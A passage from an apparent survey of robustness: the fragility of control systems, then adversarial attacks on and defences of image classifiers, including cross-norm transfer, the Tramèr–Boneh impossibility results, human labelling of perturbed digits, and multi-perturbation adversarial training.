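Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the examples. The published controller in the gain example contained a numerical error, which Mäkilä had found in 1999, but the corrected controller is also fragile. Coefficient errors of more than 0.14% can make the system unstable. Moreira and Basilio then required the design to tolerate decreases in gain and shifts in phase (the timing of the signal) as well. The new controller tolerates coefficient errors of up to 14.2% and any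 gain between 0.75 and 1.50 times the intended value. So for this example Mäkilä was right that a different criterion removes the fragility, but the new controller also loses most of the protection against increases in gain.

Their other finding is that the choice of norm can make a controller look more fragile than it is. Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured fragility by dividing the ℓ2 norm of the smallest destabilising change in the coefficients by the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients themselves. For a controller of a magnetic suspension system, this gave a tolerance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³%, which would make the controller impossible to build. The ratio is this small only because the coefficients range from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷ and the largest ones dominate the norm. The smallest destabilising change has a norm of about 1,200, and nearly all of it falls on the smallest coefficient, which changes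 by 80%.

Moreira and Basilio instead let every coefficient vary by up to the same percentage, which replaces the ball of allowed errors with a box. The suspension controller then tolerates errors of 6.58%, more than ten trillion times the earlier figure. But the gain controller with its published coefficients still tolerates only 0.04%.

Marques (1999), in *The robustness of H-infinity control*, found a similar result on a physical robot arm. The H∞ controller was fragile by the ℓ2 measure, but it still kept the arm stable when its coefficients were perturbed by 200%. The system was sensitive only to the leading coefficients, which had to change by far more than 1,000% to destabilise it.

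### Attacking the MNIST network outside its threat model

The best-documented case is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, which change each pixel by at most that amount. They released it with a public challenge to attack it under the same limit.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. They used an elastic-net attack called EAD, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

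$$c\,f(x')+\beta\|x'-x\|_1+\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

with every pixel between 0 and 1. The term f falls as a wrong class's raw score rises above the correct one's, and stops falling once the lead reaches a chosen margin κ. A larger κ makes the perturbation larger and more likely to fool other networks too. The ℓ1 term favours large changes to a few pixels, and setting β to zero leaves a pure ℓ2 attack.

Sharma and Chen computed the perturbations for 1,000 test digits on three undefended networks, then gave the altered images to the robust network. The attack therefore never used the robust network's weights. These are the results when any wrong answer counts as a success, with the sizes averaged over the successful attacks:

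| Attack | Success | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 0.999 |
| Pure ℓ2 attack, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ radius 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

The ℓ1 term matters less than the paper's title suggests. At κ = 50, the pure ℓ2 attack was almost as successful as the attack with the ℓ1 term, and its perturbations had about the same ℓ2 length. At κ = 10, the pure ℓ2 attack succeeded 4.9% of the time, but its perturbations were shorter, at 1.7 compared with 2.6.

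Whether this counts as a break depends on what the defence was claimed to resist. The claim covered ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and it held, since PGD perturbations of that size had little success when transferred in the same way. An attack that changes some pixels from black to white is far outside that limit. Sharma and Chen anticipated this objection and called the limit unrealistic. A real attacker has no reason to respect it, and a few altered pixels can be less noticeable than faint noise over the whole image.

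That argument requires the altered digits to remain recognisable, and the evidence for this is weaker than one might assume from the 99.6% success rate. To show how little EAD distorts a digit in this kind of attack, Sharma and Chen print images made with κ = 10, where the success rate was 39.9%. The perturbations that achieved 99.6% were more than twice as long as those at κ = 10. Mądry and colleagues had already warned that ℓ2 perturbations of length about 4 could cause people, as well as models, to misread a digit.

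But Mądry and colleagues had also reported quite good accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 4.5. That is hard to reconcile with an attack that succeeded 94.5% of the time at an average length of 4.2, without access to the network. The attack therefore cast serious doubt on the ℓ2 result, but not on the ℓ∞ result.

Sharma and Chen tried to fix this by training with a larger radius. At radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the retrained networks had accuracies of 95.5%, 92.7% and 91.1% against the attack used in training. At 0.4 and above, accuracy fell to about 11%, even on unaltered digits, which is roughly what a network would score by giving every image the same answer. Sharma and Chen attribute this to the visible distortion at such radii, but that can't be the whole explanation at 0.4. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white, so rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two would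 undo most changes of that size and make the digits recoverable.

### Why the first ℓ2 estimate was too high

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, measured the robustness of the same released network in three norms. For each image and norm, they ran many attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that caused an error. They compared the network with an ordinary one, an ordinary one that first rounds every pixel to black or white, and two versions of their own model, ABS. ABS learns to generate images of each digit and classifies an image as the digit whose generator reproduces it best. Every column of the table except the last shows the median size of the smallest perturbation found.

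| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 (pixels) | Accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 | 8% |
| Ordinary, with rounding | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 | 3% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 | 35% |
| ABS | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 | 80% |
| ABS, with rounding | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 | 39% |

Training against ℓ∞ perturbations roughly quadrupled the median ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example. The median ℓ2 distance rose only from 1.1 to 1.4, and the median number of pixels an attacker had to change fell from nine to four. Schott and colleagues conclude that the defence overfits to the ℓ∞ norm. They also write that the ℓ2 perturbations that fool the defended network are as small as those that fool undefended networks. This slightly overstates the similarity, since accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 rose from 8% to 35%.

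Under ℓ0 perturbations, the ℓ∞-trained network is clearly less robust than the ordinary one, even when the attack isn't carefully chosen. When Schott and colleagues turned random pixels black or white, the ordinary network failed after a median of 44 changed pixels and the ℓ∞-trained network after 13.5.

The thresholding filters in the network's first layer help to explain this. They block a change of 0.3 to a black pixel but let a change of 1 through. The ℓ∞ set used in training includes a change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels, which has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, six times the median of 1.4 for the perturbations that fooled the network. But a perturbation of length 1.4 can switch two pixels completely between black and white, and none in the ℓ∞ set does that.

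The filters also explain why the first ℓ2 measurement was so different. Mądry and colleagues had used PGD, and their results implied a median ℓ2 distance of more than 5. Schott and colleagues found a median of 4.8 with a similar gradient attack. If a filter outputs zero for a pixel, the gradient for that pixel is also zero, so it doesn't show that a large change there would help the attack. This is unintended gradient masking.

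The figure of 1.4 came from the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final decisions. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original in steps, keeping it misclassified. On the ordinary network, the Boundary Attack found a median of 1.2, slightly worse than the 1.1 from the gradient attack. The large gap on the ℓ∞-trained network therefore points to a failure of the gradient methods there, rather than to the Boundary Attack being much stronger in general. Estimating the gradients numerically, by making small changes to the image and observing the output, didn't solve the problem, as that version of the attack gave a median of 3.4.

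Even within ℓ∞, the ranking depends on the radius. At 0.3, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 88% accuracy and ABS with rounding kept 77%. Their median adversarial distances are 0.34 and 0.44, so at a radius of 0.35 the ℓ∞-trained network is below 50% accuracy and ABS with rounding is above 50%. Schott and colleagues therefore describe the ℓ∞-trained network's lead at 0.3 as an artefact of testing at the radius used in training.

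An ordinary network with rounding also matches the trained network's median of 0.34 without adversarial training, although its accuracy at 0.3 is lower, at 64%. Any method that exploits MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels can achieve much of the ℓ∞ robustness. Rounding doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks, where this network did worst of all.

The results for ABS need more caution than those for the trained network. All these distances are upper bounds, and the structure of ABS prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, which may make it look more robust than it is. Schott and colleagues designed an attack specifically for ABS to reduce this risk. They also derived a lower bound of 0.69 on its mean ℓ2 distance, well below the measured median of 2.3. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly, so it was not ready to replace adversarial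 training on photographs.

### Rotations, warps and compression

Some changes that people barely notice are very large in every norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) cites *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

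A simple example shows why ℓ∞ training does not cover them. Suppose a digit contains a vertical white stroke three pixels wide and 20 pixels high on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 pixels white. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, an ℓ2 norm of about 6.3 and an ℓ1 norm of 40, although the digit looks the same. The uncertainty set can't be enlarged to include this shift, because an ℓ∞ radius of 1 would let the opponent replace the image with any other, and an ℓ2 radius of 6.3 would include perturbations that turn one digit into another.

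Kang and colleagues tested transfer on larger images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 classes from ImageNet at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. They used five types of perturbation:

- ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes to the pixels.
- Elastic warps, which move each pixel a short distance, with neighbouring pixels moving in similar directions.
- JPEG changes, which have an ℓ∞ limit on the numbers that encode the image in the JPEG format instead of on the pixels.

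Each type of attack had six or seven sizes, which made 32 attacks. The researchers trained a separate network against each type at each of several sizes, then tested every network against every attack. The attacker had to make the network choose a particular wrong class, picked at random, which is harder than causing any error at all.

Training against elastic warps transferred worst. At training sizes of 4 or more, it generally raised accuracy against warps of those sizes but lowered accuracy against all the other types of attack. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search had found the worst warps, even with extra steps, so the robustness to warps may be overstated, but the lower accuracy against the other attacks doesn't depend on that search.

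Robustness transferred better from training against ℓ2 attacks than from training against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained ones under ℓ∞ attacks but more accurate under all the other types, including warps and JPEG changes. Against the stronger half of the attacks, a single network trained at the largest ℓ2 size did about as well as, or better than, the best ℓ∞-trained network for each attack. Kang and colleagues treat this as some evidence that ℓ2 is the better norm to train against when the threat is unknown, though the results come from one architecture and one set of images.

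They also show that a badly chosen range of perturbation sizes can distort a study of transfer. If one attack runs only at weak settings and another only at strong ones, the second will appear to defeat every defence. In their own data, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger when only part of the range was kept than they did in the full results. They recommend starting each range at a size where a network trained against the attack is about as accurate as an ordinary network, and ending it where even the trained network loses much of its accuracy or where the changes would confuse a person. The finding about elastic training meets this standard because it holds over a range of sizes and doesn't require a warp of a given size to match an ℓ2 change of a given length.

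### How far robustness transfers in fine-tuned models

Many developers now fine-tune a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a large study of whether robustness transfers in this setting. It covers 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, two training losses (standard adversarial training and TRADES) and three fine-tuning procedures. Fine-tuning every combination on each of six image collections produced 1,440 models.

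All the models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations with a radius of 4/255. The tests then used five conditions, which gave 7,200 accuracy measurements:

| Test condition | Size | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | None | Ordinary accuracy |
| ℓ∞ attack | 4/255 | The training threat |
| ℓ2 attack | 2 | Transfer |
| ℓ1 attack | 75 | Transfer |
| Common corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression | Level 3 of 5 | Transfer |

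On two of the six collections, one of object photographs and one of aerial land-use images, the best model had an accuracy above 80% in all five conditions. Training against a single norm was therefore enough to make these models usefully robust to three kinds of change not included in the fine-tuning.

Results varied widely, however. The paper ranks 80 models, each a pretrained network combined with a loss, by their total accuracy over the five conditions and six collections. The averages below are these totals divided by 30. When all weights were trained for 50 passes through the training data, the best model averaged 66%, the median about 36% and the worst 9%. The best model used TRADES, and the same pretrained network averaged 53% with standard adversarial training. After only five passes, no model averaged more than 26%.

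The best model was ConvNeXt-Base, a large convolutional network pretrained with ordinary supervised learning on about 22,000 classes of images. Networks that had adversarial training before fine-tuning performed best when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer, but the best of them ranked ninth after the full 50 passes of fine-tuning.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also measures how closely the model rankings agree between conditions. The average rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean the same ranking under every condition. It was 0.85 among the large models and 0.61 among the small ones. Ordinary accuracy correlated most strongly with accuracy under common corruptions and most weakly with accuracy under ℓ1 attack.

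A high rank correlation helps in choosing between models, because the most accurate model under ℓ∞ attack is then likely to be among the most accurate under attacks in the other norms. It doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose when the norm changes. If every model's accuracy fell from about 80% under ℓ∞ attack to about 10% under ℓ1 attack, and their order stayed the same, the correlation would still be 1.

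The study's design limits what it can show about transfer. It did not include models fine-tuned without adversarial training for comparison, so some of the accuracy under common corruptions may come from pretraining rather than from training on ℓ∞ perturbations. The attacks may also have been weaker than in a standard AutoAttack test, because the paper's description suggests that the study applied only one of the four attacks to each test image.

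The ℓ1 result should not be read as general protection. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network did well under ℓ2 attack but kept only 11.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attack. The ℓ1 radius was 12 in that test and 75 in the fine-tuning study, which used much larger images. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ limit on every entry has an ℓ1 size of about 96 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 2,360 on the larger images, so the ℓ1 radius was 12% of that size in the CIFAR-10 test and 3% in the fine-tuning study. By this rough measure, the ℓ1 attack that the fine-tuned models withstood was about four times milder. The ℓ2 radii were much closer, at 29% and 33% of the corresponding ℓ2 sizes, and both studies found that robustness could transfer well to ℓ2 attacks.

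## Why protection in one norm can exclude protection in another

Training against a second norm as well may be enough to fix a model that fails outside its training norm, but for some data no model can resist both kinds of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) for a problem much like the earlier comparison of rules A and B, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The main difference is that the features are noisy.

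### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ equals y with high probability p₀, and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. The mean is small because η = α/√d for some constant α.

If d = 400 and α = 2, then η = 0.1, and a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. The sum of all 400 weak features has a mean of 40 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 20, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. If p₀ is also 97.7%, the strong feature and this sum predict the label of an unaltered input equally well.

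An ℓ∞ opponent with a radius of 2η = 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. This changes their means from 0.1 to −0.1, so they match the weak features of the opposite class. The strong feature changes by at most 0.2. An ℓ1 opponent with a radius of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1. If it changes the weak features instead, their sum falls by at most 2.

| Rule | Unaltered | ℓ∞ radius 0.2 | ℓ1 radius 2 | Average error under attack |
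|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 51.1% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.1% | 50.3% |

Neither rule does better than a coin toss when we average over the two attacks.

### Why no classifier escapes

Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem extends this to every classifier f. Let R be the error rate under the worst perturbation in a set. With an ℓ∞ radius of 2η and an ℓ1 radius of 2,

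$$\tfrac12\big(R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

The proof uses only the two attacks described above. They produce these inputs:

| True label | Attack | Strong feature looks | Weak features look |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞ | Positive | Negative |
| −1 | ℓ1 | Positive | Negative |
| +1 | ℓ1 | Negative | Positive |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | Negative | Positive |

The top two rows have the same distribution but opposite labels, and so do the bottom two. A classifier that gains accuracy on one row of a pair loses the same amount on the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and stronger attacks could only lower the total.

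Tramèr and Boneh call such perturbation types mutually exclusive. On a two-class problem, no classifier can then have an error below one half when averaged over the two types. A model that always gives the same answer already achieves one half. The error against an opponent who chooses the worse type for each input is at least as high as the average, so union accuracy can't exceed one half either. Extra capacity doesn't help, because the bound holds for every function of the input.

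The result extends to other pairs of dual norms, but not to ℓ2, which is its own dual. Flipping the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 in any norm. Flipping all the weak features takes 0.2 in ℓ∞, 4 in ℓ2 and 80 in ℓ1 when there are 400 of them. With 40,000 weak features, the ℓ∞ size falls to 0.02, the ℓ2 size stays at 4 and the ℓ1 size rises to 800. The conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 therefore gets sharper as the number of features grows.

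### Noise against rotations and translations

The second theorem replaces the ℓ1 opponent with one who rotates or shifts the image slightly. The features now form a grid, and the strong feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. All the weak features have the same distribution, so rearranging them removes no information. A small rotation or shift matters only because it can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

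A classifier can resist these movements by ignoring all N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but an ℓ∞ opponent can flip those. It can resist ℓ∞ noise by relying on the strong feature, but then an opponent that moves features can swap it with a nearby weak one. Weak features vary enough that, among 48 of them, several usually look like a strong feature of the opposite class. Because the swap is slightly detectable, the bound is a little weaker than before. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

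Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound by simulation for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has an error of at most 8% under ℓ∞ noise, and another has an error of at most 5% under shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two.

### Opponents who mix perturbations

Union accuracy is measured against an opponent who picks one perturbation type for each input. An opponent might instead combine types on the same input, for example by using 60% of the ℓ∞ radius and 40% of the ℓ1 radius.

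Combining the two attack types gains the opponent nothing against a linear classifier when both are norm-bounded. By the dual-norm identity, the largest drop in the score that each type can cause is proportional to its radius. Suppose the full ℓ∞ allowance lowers the score by 5 and the full ℓ1 allowance lowers it by 3. An attack that uses 60% of the ℓ∞ allowance and 40% of the ℓ1 allowance then lowers it by 4.2, which is less than the ℓ∞ attack achieves alone. The same is true of any model that is linear within the perturbation sets around the data.

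Nonlinear models can lose this protection. Tramèr and Boneh enlarge the ℓ1 radius to 3 and reduce the ℓ∞ radius to 1.5η, which is 0.15 in the example with 400 features. The rule

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(3\,\operatorname{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big)$$

then has some resistance to both. It uses only the sign of the strong feature, so the ℓ1 opponent gains nothing by pushing that feature further once the sign has changed, and the rest of the allowance does little to the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh put the union error at no more than 35%. Their calculation charges the opponent 2 for changing the sign, although just over 1 is enough, and correcting this gives about 36% for 400 features. An opponent who uses two-thirds of the ℓ∞ radius and one-third of the ℓ1 radius can do much more. The ℓ1 part sets the strong feature to zero, and the ℓ∞ part moves the mean of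 every weak feature to zero. The altered input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%.

Mixing noise with movement can defeat even a linear classifier on inputs where neither works alone. The full movement allowance lets the opponent choose among N positions, but the most damaging swap may need only two of them. With N = 49, that swap uses 4% of the movement allowance and leaves 96% of the noise allowance. Suppose an input has a score of 1.1, and the full noise or the best swap would each lower it by 1. Neither alone changes the answer, but the swap and 96% of the noise together lower the score by 1.96, which makes it negative and changes the answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such inputs exist whenever N is above 2 and the classifier gives every feature a positive weight, with the largest weight on the strong feature. The theorem doesn't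 establish how common these inputs are.

### How far the theorems reach

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data are much more complicated than this artificial model. The conflict depends on the strong feature occupying a single entry, which an ℓ1 opponent can flip. If the same feature appeared in three entries, their sum would be 3 or −3. An ℓ1 opponent with a radius of 2 could reduce a sum of 3 only to 1, and an ℓ∞ opponent with a radius of 0.2 could reduce it only to 2.4. A classifier using this sum would keep its 97.7% accuracy under both attacks. An object in a photograph usually covers many pixels, so some real features may well be robust in several norms.

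The result depends just as much on the radii. In the original model, the strong feature alone gives 97.7% accuracy against both adversaries if the ℓ1 radius is below 1. We therefore cannot infer the error under smaller perturbations from an error of one half at a radius of 2.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, give a more general result for a small radius ε. The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error on unaltered data. In any bounded region, the distance from it to the best robust classifier is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth enough. This holds for any norm if the classifier can take any shape and the class densities meet certain regularity conditions. The best ℓ1 and ℓ∞ classifiers are therefore both close to the Bayes classifier when their radii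 are small, so the conflict between them must fade as the radii shrink.

The theorem doesn't give a safe radius, however. Its constants depend on the data and typically grow with the number of features. With a finite sample, the number of examples needed can be of the order of (1/ε)³ᵈ for radius ε and d features, which is 10³⁰ for a radius of 0.1 and ten features. Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier proofs that robustness and accuracy are incompatible for linear classifiers. More flexible models can remove that conflict, but not the conflict in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem.

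*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) strengthens the case for a trade-off between protection against norm-bounded noise and protection against changes of colour. It assumes that the model's loss must change at some minimum rate along a direction u that matters for the task. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), the rate is 1, and the first axis represents a change of colour. The shortest gradient that achieves the rate is u itself, with an ℓ2 length of 1. A model that ignores colour needs a gradient with no component on the first axis, and the shortest is (0, 1.25). For small perturbations, its worst-case loss under ℓ2 noise then rises 25% faster. Ignoring colour therefore weakens protection against ℓ2 noise but does not exclude it. If u were (0.1, 0.995), the loss would rise only 0.5% faster.

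Xie and colleagues report CIFAR-100 results for two methods of training against both ℓ∞ and colour attacks. One method kept 25.5% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but only 2.9% under the colour attack. The other kept 4.7% under the ℓ∞ attack and 30.3% under the colour attack. These results fit the analysis, but they aren't a direct test of it because the two methods also differ in other ways.

The best model can also differ between norms even when protection in one does not exclude protection in the other. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) includes an example in which a small ℓ∞ attack changes the optimal weights by the same amount in every coordinate, which generally turns them away from the direction that carries the signal. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, subtracting 0.1 from each changes their ratio from 1.33 to 1.4. By contrast, Tanner, Vilucchio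 and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, find that a linear classifier can defend some directions in the data without losing accuracy.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) splits the union error into the error in the norm where the model does worse and the share of inputs that fail only in the other norm. Training against the worse norm alone may leave that share large. On CIFAR-10, the paper's ℓ∞-trained network had a certified accuracy of 6.0% under ℓ2 perturbations, and its ℓ2-trained network had 0% under ℓ∞. These figures may be low partly because the bounds are loose, since a failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists.

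### When the perturbation set contains other classes

The theorems so far assume that a perturbation never changes the true label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) examined what happens when it does. An ordinary adversarial example changes only the model's answer, whereas an invariance-based example changes only the true label. A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust to ordinary adversarial examples but completely exposed to invariance-based ones.

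An example with two spheres shows that a classifier can score almost 100% on test data and still have two faults: it can change its answer when the correct class stays the same, and keep its answer when the correct class changes. The task is to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The classifier measures the point's length but ignores ten of the coordinates. An opponent can move a point around the outer sphere, shifting some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. The opponent can also take a point on the inner sphere and add length in the ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, and the classifier's answer won't change. A search for changed answers finds only the first fault, at points on the outer sphere.

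In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why choosing a better radius may not solve the problem. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an input's true label. If the norm doesn't match human perception, some harmless perturbations are larger than ε*. A model that is robust only within a radius below ε* may still fail on these. If the radius is above ε*, the set includes an input from another class, which a model that is robust over the whole set must get wrong. In one of their photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a perturbation of ℓ2 size 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

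Constructing a distance that matches the true labels everywhere is provably as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would make no mistakes. A less ambitious aim is to exclude perturbations that change the true label from the set of allowed perturbations. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a measure of threat under which allowed perturbations never change the true label, so any prediction that differs from the original label is an error.

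### Asking people to label the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the closest training digit of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the test digit to look more like that training digit while keeping the change within a norm limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

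| Alteration | Automated success | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

No unaltered digit changed its label. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 therefore contains a different digit for at least a quarter of the hand-edited images. The true share could be higher, because either method may miss such a digit.

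They then ran several networks on the images whose label had changed for most people. The figures are the share of images on which the network gave the new human label:

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | ℓ∞ radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ABS, with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ∞-trained (radius 0.3) | 56% | 0% | 16% |

All the robust networks matched people less often than the ordinary one. The ℓ∞ percentages come from small sets of images, and even the ordinary network matched people on only a third of those at radius 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks at increasing ℓ∞ radii. Agreement with people fell as the radius grew, and was already below the ordinary network's at radii under 0.1. So training even at a radius too small to include many other digits seems to make a network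 less responsive to changes that matter.

A certified network can still keep an image's original label when people would change it. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but the human label 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but its definition treats the original label as correct for every image within the radius.

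Rounding the pixels would recover most of the original digits, so the original label is still in the image in some sense. But people see the grey strokes and read a different digit. The networks are wrong only if human judgement is the standard, which is the usual assumption in image recognition.

Tramèr and colleagues also explain how a network can be robust over too large a set and still score well on the test data. MNIST contains neat, centred digits and very few ambiguous ones, so the mistake doesn't lower test accuracy. MNIST also contains features that predict the label without defining it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an eight, and ℓ∞ noise of 0.4 doesn't remove it. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

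### Evidence from photographs

On CIFAR-10, the problem arises at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of the attacked test images correctly. This estimate is based on the answers of only three team members and assumes that people correctly label every image that the network does. The reviewers judged 727 images invalid, and on 39% of these, the network and most of the reviewers chose the same wrong class. The network's answer changed along with human perception on these images, but the benchmark counted it as an error.

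Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four robust ImageNet networks with people on images that don't come from a norm ball. They used a generative model to make 1,008 images, each classified differently by two of the networks, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each network matched an individual participant's choice about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the other participants' majority choice matched it at least 85% of the time.

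The average has to be close to one half because the two networks disagree on every image and people must pick one of their two answers, so exactly one network matches each choice. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer test. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The four networks used to make the images were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, and the other 17 came from the top of the RobustBench ranking at that radius. Reznik and colleagues therefore show that robustness to such perturbations does not guarantee human-like class boundaries, but they do not show that it moves the boundaries further from human ones.

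## Training against several kinds of perturbation at once

The theorems on conflicting norms concern artificial data at particular radii, so experiments are needed to find out how well one network can resist several kinds of perturbation on real images. Since 2019, researchers have approached this question by changing the set used in adversarial training. Suppose S₁, …, S_K are the sets for K perturbation types, such as an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ1 ball. If their union replaces S in the min-max objective, the opponent can choose both the type and the perturbation for each image, as in union accuracy. The union is harder to search than a single ball because it isn't convex, and the training methods differ mainly in how they search it.

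### Average loss or worst type

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two rules, both of which run a separate attack for every type on every training image. Let Lₖ be the loss under attack k. Average training (AVG) minimises the mean of these losses, and worst-type training (MAX) minimises the largest:

$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k,\qquad L_{\max}=\max_k L_k$$

Suppose an image has a loss of 1.0 under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.6 under the ℓ1 attack. Training on the average loss, 0.8, uses both perturbations to update the weights, while worst-type training uses only the ℓ∞ perturbation because its loss is higher. Worst-type training matches union accuracy more closely, since union accuracy counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. However, the worst type can change from one step to the next, which makes training less stable.

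Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, combined the two rules. Their opponent also chooses a weight wₖ for each type. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1:

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_k w_kL_k-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_k\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

The second term penalises unequal weights. A very large γ gives average training, and γ = 0 gives worst-type training. In the example, γ = 1 produces weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while any γ up to 0.4 puts all the weight on the ℓ∞ attack.

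### The first results

For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues, with radii of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in ℓ1. They also paired ℓ∞ noise with spatial changes (rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels). For comparison, they trained specialist networks, each against one type of perturbation. If joint training did not reduce robustness, a joint network's union accuracy could equal the lower of the two specialists' accuracies, each measured on the type that specialist was trained against.

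| Images and perturbation types | Weaker specialist, own type | Best specialist, union | AVG, union | MAX, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial | 71.0% | 8.7% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ (0.3) and spatial | 91.4% | 0.2% | 82.9% | 83.8% |

Joint training helped a great deal, but usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with training against one type of perturbation. The joint CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the extra error appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both types.

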